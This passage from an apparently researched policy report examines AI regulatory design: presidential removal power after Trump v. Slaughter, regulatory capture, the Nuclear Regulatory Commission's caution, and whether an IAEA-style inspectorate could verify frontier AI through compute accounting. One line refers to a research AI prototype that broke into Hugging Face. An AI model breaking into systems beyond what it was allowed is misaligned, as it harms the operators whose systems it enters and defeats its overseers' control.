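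In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Federal Trade Commission members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the legal grounds for removal. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners.

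The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that the president must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. That includes officials who write binding rules, decide cases inside an agency or sue on behalf of the United States. The majority also argued that voters can hold the president responsible for the government's actions only if the president controls the people who carry them out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

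On the same day, the court treated the Federal Reserve differently, voting 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, keep her seat while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the exception depends on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator could not claim.

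| Tool | Purpose | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Keeps a leader in office after a change of president | Lawful, but the president can probably end it early |
| Multi-member board | Stops one person from deciding alone | Lawful, but the president can probably dismiss members |
| Dismissal only for cause | Prevents punishment for an unwelcome decision | Probably invalid for the head of any agency that regulates companies |
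| Own funding | Avoids a yearly vote in Congress | Not directly affected, but a new head can decline to use the money |
| Senate confirmation | Gives senators a say in who leads | Not affected |
| Minimum number of members for a decision | Stops a depleted board from acting | Probably lawful, but dismissals can then paralyse the agency |

The last of these risks has already occurred at the National Labor Relations Board, which had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed a member that January. A president who wanted an AI board to do nothing could use the same method.

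Under Trahan's November version of the FRONTIER bill, the head of the AI office would need the Senate's approval and would almost certainly be removable at will. The law is less clear for the Under Secretary in the July text, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court did not decide whether Congress may protect officials appointed by a department head from removal. Earlier rulings allowed such protection for officials with limited duties and no power to make policy. The Under Secretary would write binding rules for an industry, so courts would probably strike down a clause protecting that official from removal.

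Congress has more freedom with a body that only tests models and publishes the results. The court left open whether an agency with no executive power could have leaders protected from removal. Congress could also put the testers in its own branch of government, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and does not answer to the president. The testers could not compel a developer to cooperate, so they would need an executive agency to obtain access for them. This arrangement would make test results harder to suppress, while officials whom the president controls would still handle orders and fines. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for AI.

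A simpler safeguard would be a law requiring the regulator to publish each assessment within, say, 60 days and to give a written reason for anything it leaves out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The ruling does not limit the states, so New York could give its AI office a protected board if the state constitution allows one.

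### Setting the standard and applying it

Executive Order 14409 also concentrates power at a lower level, because the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and applies it. Suppose a model scores 62 on a classified hacking test. The director could set the threshold at 65 to spare the developer, or at 60 out of distrust for the company, and outsiders would know neither the score nor the threshold.

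According to Budd's letter, the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency work on the threshold together, which would somewhat reduce the director's power. But the director still makes the final designation and, by Budd's account, decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors, with government officials keeping the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The proposal would protect the process from industry better than from politics. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors, and it already has contracts with these centres. A centre that wanted its contract renewed might hesitate to tell the NSA director that a threshold was wrong. The order could reduce this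 risk by requiring that the threshold be set before anyone tests a model and that any disagreement go to the intelligence committees in Congress.

### How an industry captures its regulator

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally seek regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Companies want the government to keep competitors out or prices high, and politicians want votes and money in return.

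The public often loses this contest because the harm is spread across many people. Suppose a licensing rule raises the profits of five companies by $200 million each and costs each of 340 million Americans $4. The public loses $1.36 billion and the companies gain $1 billion, but each company has enough at stake to hire lobbyists, while few people would spend an afternoon fighting over $4.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways, which opposed the competition, had less to lose. His theory only partly fits the history of airline regulation. For 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new companies off the main routes, as he would have predicted. But in 1978 Congress began to remove those controls, even though most large airlines wanted to keep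 them.

A large AI developer might welcome an expensive licence that smaller rivals could not afford. The current state laws offer little of this advantage because their main duties don't apply to smaller companies. A small regulator is more likely to come under developers' influence because it relies on them to explain what is technically possible. It can limit that dependence by running its own tests and consulting academics, customers and smaller companies before it accepts that a precaution is impractical.

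### Officials who leave for industry

Evidence is mixed on the common assumption that officials who hope for a job in industry will go easy on it. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had obtained tougher results. A strong record in court apparently made them more attractive to employers. However, the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

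David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American bank regulators. More of them moved to private jobs when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that banks hire people who understand demanding rules, but not the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. Regulators could still profit by making rules more complicated than necessary, since that would raise the value of their knowledge.

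However, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality.

The difference may lie in the kind of work. A commission lawyer shows skill by winning contested cases, often against companies that will never be employers. An examiner decides privately whether to grant a request from a firm that may be hiring. An AI regulator would have staff doing both kinds of work. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw that a developer missed will impress every developer, but someone who decides whether a developer's safeguards are adequate may be judging one of only five likely employers.

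American criminal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect a company while they are negotiating a job with it. An AI regulator could add a two-year ban on officials joining a developer whose safeguards they had approved, but leave them free to join other developers.

### The nuclear regulator and excessive caution

An agency can resist both politicians and industry and still do harm by blocking useful work. Opponents of new regulators often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, and Ro Khanna's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI agency revived the old dispute about that commission.

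Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Of the reactors that utilities first proposed after the commission opened, the first to enter commercial service was Vogtle 3 in Georgia, in July 2023. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million getting its first design approved, and final certification came six years after it applied.

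The commission has little reason to consider the expense or harm that such delays cause. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that it may not consider expense when deciding what "adequate protection" of the public requires. But going without nuclear power can also kill people. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan shut down its reactors in 2011 caused more deaths than the Fukushima accident, because people used less heating in cold weather.

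Regulation explains only part of the decline in reactor building. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. Most of the fall in orders came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which led the commission to tighten its rules.

Studies of construction costs also point to several causes. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that costs rose sharply for American reactors under construction at the time of the accident. New rules probably contributed, since changing a half-built plant is expensive. Costs fell in South Korea, where companies built the same designs repeatedly. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) calculated that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the American cost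 increase between 1976 and 1987. They found that the cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules were only partly responsible.

Recent projects have had trouble for other reasons too. The commission had approved NuScale's design, but the company's first planned plant was cancelled in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen. France has a different regulator, but its Flamanville 3 reactor started up 12 years late. The commission probably made reactors considerably more expensive after 1979, but it did not cause the earlier collapse in orders, and faster approvals alone would not have made most recent projects cheap.

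Politicians have since pushed the commission to move faster. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. That December the commission finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. The review may have been faster because the commission cut unnecessary work, or because its staff felt pressure to ask fewer questions. Serious accidents are so rare that many years could pass before anyone could tell which from the safety record.

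Caution can do hidden harm in AI as well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities and weak safeguards. A regulator that had banned all use of Mythos Preview would have denied defenders that head start without stopping GLM-5.3. The report comes from Anthropic staff, who have an interest in defending the release, but it supports restricting who can use a dangerous model before banning it outright. A regulator that does impose a ban should publish an estimate of the harm the delay will cause alongside the danger the ban is meant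 to prevent, and review both when the order comes up for renewal.

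## An international inspectorate and the record of the IAEA

No American or European regulator could have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 in China. The EU can fine foreign developers that sell in its market, but they can avoid fines by staying out of it. One proposed answer is an international inspectorate, often called an "IAEA for AI" after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

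### From an "IAEA for AI" to the Paris Call

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, is the best-known version of the idea. It proposed an international authority over any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their models. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought tracking computing and energy use could make this practical, and expected companies and individual countries to adopt parts of the scheme first. The proposed authority would have more power than the IAEA, which can't order a country to shut down a reactor. The following month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

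By 2026 governments were discussing something weaker. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. None of the original signatories came from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. OpenAI had also changed its emphasis. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company wanted Washington to lead a coalition on standards, while American officials explored a possible hotline with China.

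France then hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one of the companies, Sakana AI. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

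The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish findings that aren't sensitive. Developers also promise shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use, which most national laws neglect. But they need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration creates no inspectors and sets no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. The Dutch version adds "verification" to the Canadian version's list of urgent priorities, but neither specifies who would do it. The French safety group CeSIA fairly criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power.

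Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (AFP, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

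A year is very little time. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, the IAEA opened in July 1957, and it began inspecting countries' entire civilian nuclear programmes only in the early 1970s. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the negotiating.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. Safeguards inspectors check whether any nuclear material has gone missing, while a domestic nuclear regulator checks whether a reactor is safe to run.

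1. Declaration: the country lists its nuclear material and facilities, and reports changes.
2. Inspection: inspectors check the layout of each plant, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples for laboratories. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits.
3. Conclusion: every year the agency states whether the evidence shows that the country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use. For some countries it can also conclude that there is no sign of undeclared material.
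4. Referral: if a country breaks its agreement, the director general tells the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. The board asks the country to put things right and reports the breach to the UN Security Council.
5. Penalty: the board can cut off the agency's technical help, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. Any of its five permanent members can veto them.

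The central calculation is an ordinary stock check:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and ends with 507, 3 kilograms are missing. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

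Even this measurement has limits. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel. If the accounts were accurate to within 1 percent, an 80-kilogram loss, enough plutonium for ten bombs, could go undetected each year. The agency therefore also relies on cameras and continuous monitoring at such plants.

In 2024 the IAEA's safeguards programme had a regular budget of about €160 million, plus voluntary contributions. Roughly 300 inspectors covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations and made about 3,000 visits. The regular budget works out to around €120,000 per location, less than half Brundage and colleagues' estimate for their cheapest AI audit. The cost is this low because many sites are simple and change little from year to year.

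### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. They did not know that Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. Iraq's agreement gave them routine access only to places where it had declared material.

Iraq's secret weapons programme became known after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. That April the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment. In September, Iraq held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days after they found documents describing the programme. The inspectors continued their work, and by the late 1990s they had dismantled what they found.

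The IAEA responded to the failure with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. A country that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places where no nuclear material has been declared, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of it. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a country that is hiding nuclear activities can decline to join.

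An AI inspectorate confined to released models or registered data centres would repeat the IAEA's original mistake. The research prototype that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would not have been on a list of released models.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed, and the United States invaded anyway. The inspectors were right, but the Security Council could not make the United States, its most powerful member, act on their findings.

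### North Korea's refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite photographs showed two sites where it might have hidden the waste.

In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. It had the legal right to ask but could not enter without permission. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board reported the country to the Security Council, which passed a resolution in May calling on North Korea to comply. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained.

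The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in October 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze until the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea has not admitted them since April 2009.

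The case was a technical success, because a small team with good laboratories caught a false declaration within months. The freeze also stopped North Korea from making new plutonium at its main site for about eight years. But the IAEA could not use its finding to gain access, and it has not since demanded a special inspection over a state's refusal.

### Iran's closed sites

The IAEA began investigating Iran's secret enrichment work in 2003. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and unusually close inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified.

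On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, though it had been preparing the operation for much longer, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check what happened to it.

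Another war began on 28 February 2026 and also damaged nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). In October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). A month later the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which was undamaged (EconoTimes, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*, 2026).

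*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that at a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The bombed sites were still closed more than 17 months after the first strikes.

Iran replies that it can't discuss monitoring while other countries threaten to attack it (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state media (PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The bombing did not end Iran's obligation to accept inspections, but a government has a strong reason to keep inspectors out if it thinks what they record about its sites could be used to choose targets.

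### Who controls the inspectors

A national regulator can ask a court to enforce its right to a company's records, but an international inspector needs the host government's cooperation for every visit. Iraq accepted broader inspections only after losing the 1991 Gulf War. If a government refuses access, the IAEA can't send in police, but it can report the refusal, and other countries may respond with sanctions.

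The veto matters even more for AI. Most nuclear inspections take place in countries without one. The treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, though each has volunteered some civilian sites. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would have to concentrate on two countries that can block any penalty against themselves or an ally.

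The 2015 Iran deal included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which weakened their effect. A similar clause could work in an AI treaty, but the United States and China would have to accept it in advance.

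The inspected countries also control the money. The IAEA's budget needs a two-thirds majority of its members, and from the mid-1980s until 2003 they barely let it grow faster than inflation, even as the amount of material under safeguards rose sharply. The United States has traditionally paid about a quarter of the budget, which gives it the same kind of leverage as the largest company in the levy example, and no court can make a government pay.

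### Plutonium, chips and weights

Safeguards work because a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both hard to produce, but AI has no exact equivalent of these materials.

| | Plutonium | Large computing sites | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard to obtain | Needs a reactor and a plant to process used fuel | Needs many advanced chips and a large power supply | Easy to copy once someone has them |
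| What inspectors could measure | Weight and composition | Number of chips, electricity and hours of use | Whether a known copy is in the right place |
| Sign of a diversion | Less material than the accounts show | Missing chips or unexplained hours of use | Often none, because the original stays put |
| Amount that matters | 8 kilograms | No agreed amount; several laws use 10²⁶ operations | One copy |

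A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Inspectors could check who has access to the copies they know about, but they could not determine how many others exist. Guarding copies serves no purpose once the developer has published the weights, as with many Chinese models.

Computing sites are a more promising target. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI can't do without it. Inspectors could track shipments of chips, or manufacturers could build chips that help report how their owners use them. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because many countries mine uranium but only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines used to print the most advanced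 chips.

The IAEA's stock check has a rough equivalent for computing. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 of these chips could finish it in 29 days and would draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or the power company. Over a year the site supplies 876 million chip-hours. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the missing 8.8 million would be enough for about one-eighth of such a run. By this measure, the accounting would be better than at a large plutonium plant.

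That advantage could disappear quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the run would take 7.7 million chip-hours after two years and fit inside the 1 percent. A developer could also split the work among 50 sites with 2,000 chips each. Training would be slower, but the sites would look like ordinary data centres.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. The same chips train models and serve customers, and a company can now improve a finished model considerably by having it generate and check its own practice problems. Nuclear inspectors can account for plutonium without establishing what anyone intended to do with it, but AI inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from heavy customer use. To do that, they would need records that companies consider among their most valuable secrets.

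### How far the analogy holds

Supporters can point out that nuclear safeguards have been useful without being perfect. No country is known to have secretly built a bomb from declared material while inspectors had full access to it. Countries that cheated usually built a separate, secret supply or expelled the inspectors, and both take time and alarm other countries. An AI inspectorate could likewise make a secret training run slower and riskier. It would also let rivals check compliance with a shared limit instead of relying on each other's word. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

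The main arguments against an international AI inspectorate concern politics and speed. Under the nuclear treaty, most countries were without nuclear weapons and agreed not to acquire them in return for civilian technology. Under an AI treaty, the two leading countries would have to open their most valuable industry to foreign inspectors, who might include spies. Enforcement might also be too slow. A hidden nuclear programme usually takes years to produce a weapon, but a stolen model can be used the day it is stolen. A developer could also train a successor to a model before the inspectorate's board had met and referred the case to the Security Council.

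The first case seems stronger for large training runs, and the second for models that already exist. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, inspectors could probably detect a gross violation at a large site for the next few years, but they could not track model weights. Nothing suggests that such an agreement is close.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends auditing models above a computing threshold, along with their developers' security and governance. An international network of national AI safety institutes, rather than a new central agency, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes already have staff who know how to test models, but countries such as the United States and Britain would first have to give their institutes power over developers.

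The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, may be a better precedent than the IAEA for inspecting private companies in powerful countries. Its inspectors routinely visit chemical plants in the United States and China. A member can demand a surprise inspection of another member's site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it. No country has ever done so. When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Congress would probably want similar exceptions for AI, but if inspectors couldn't test a model on their own computers, they couldn't do much of what an independent evaluation requires.
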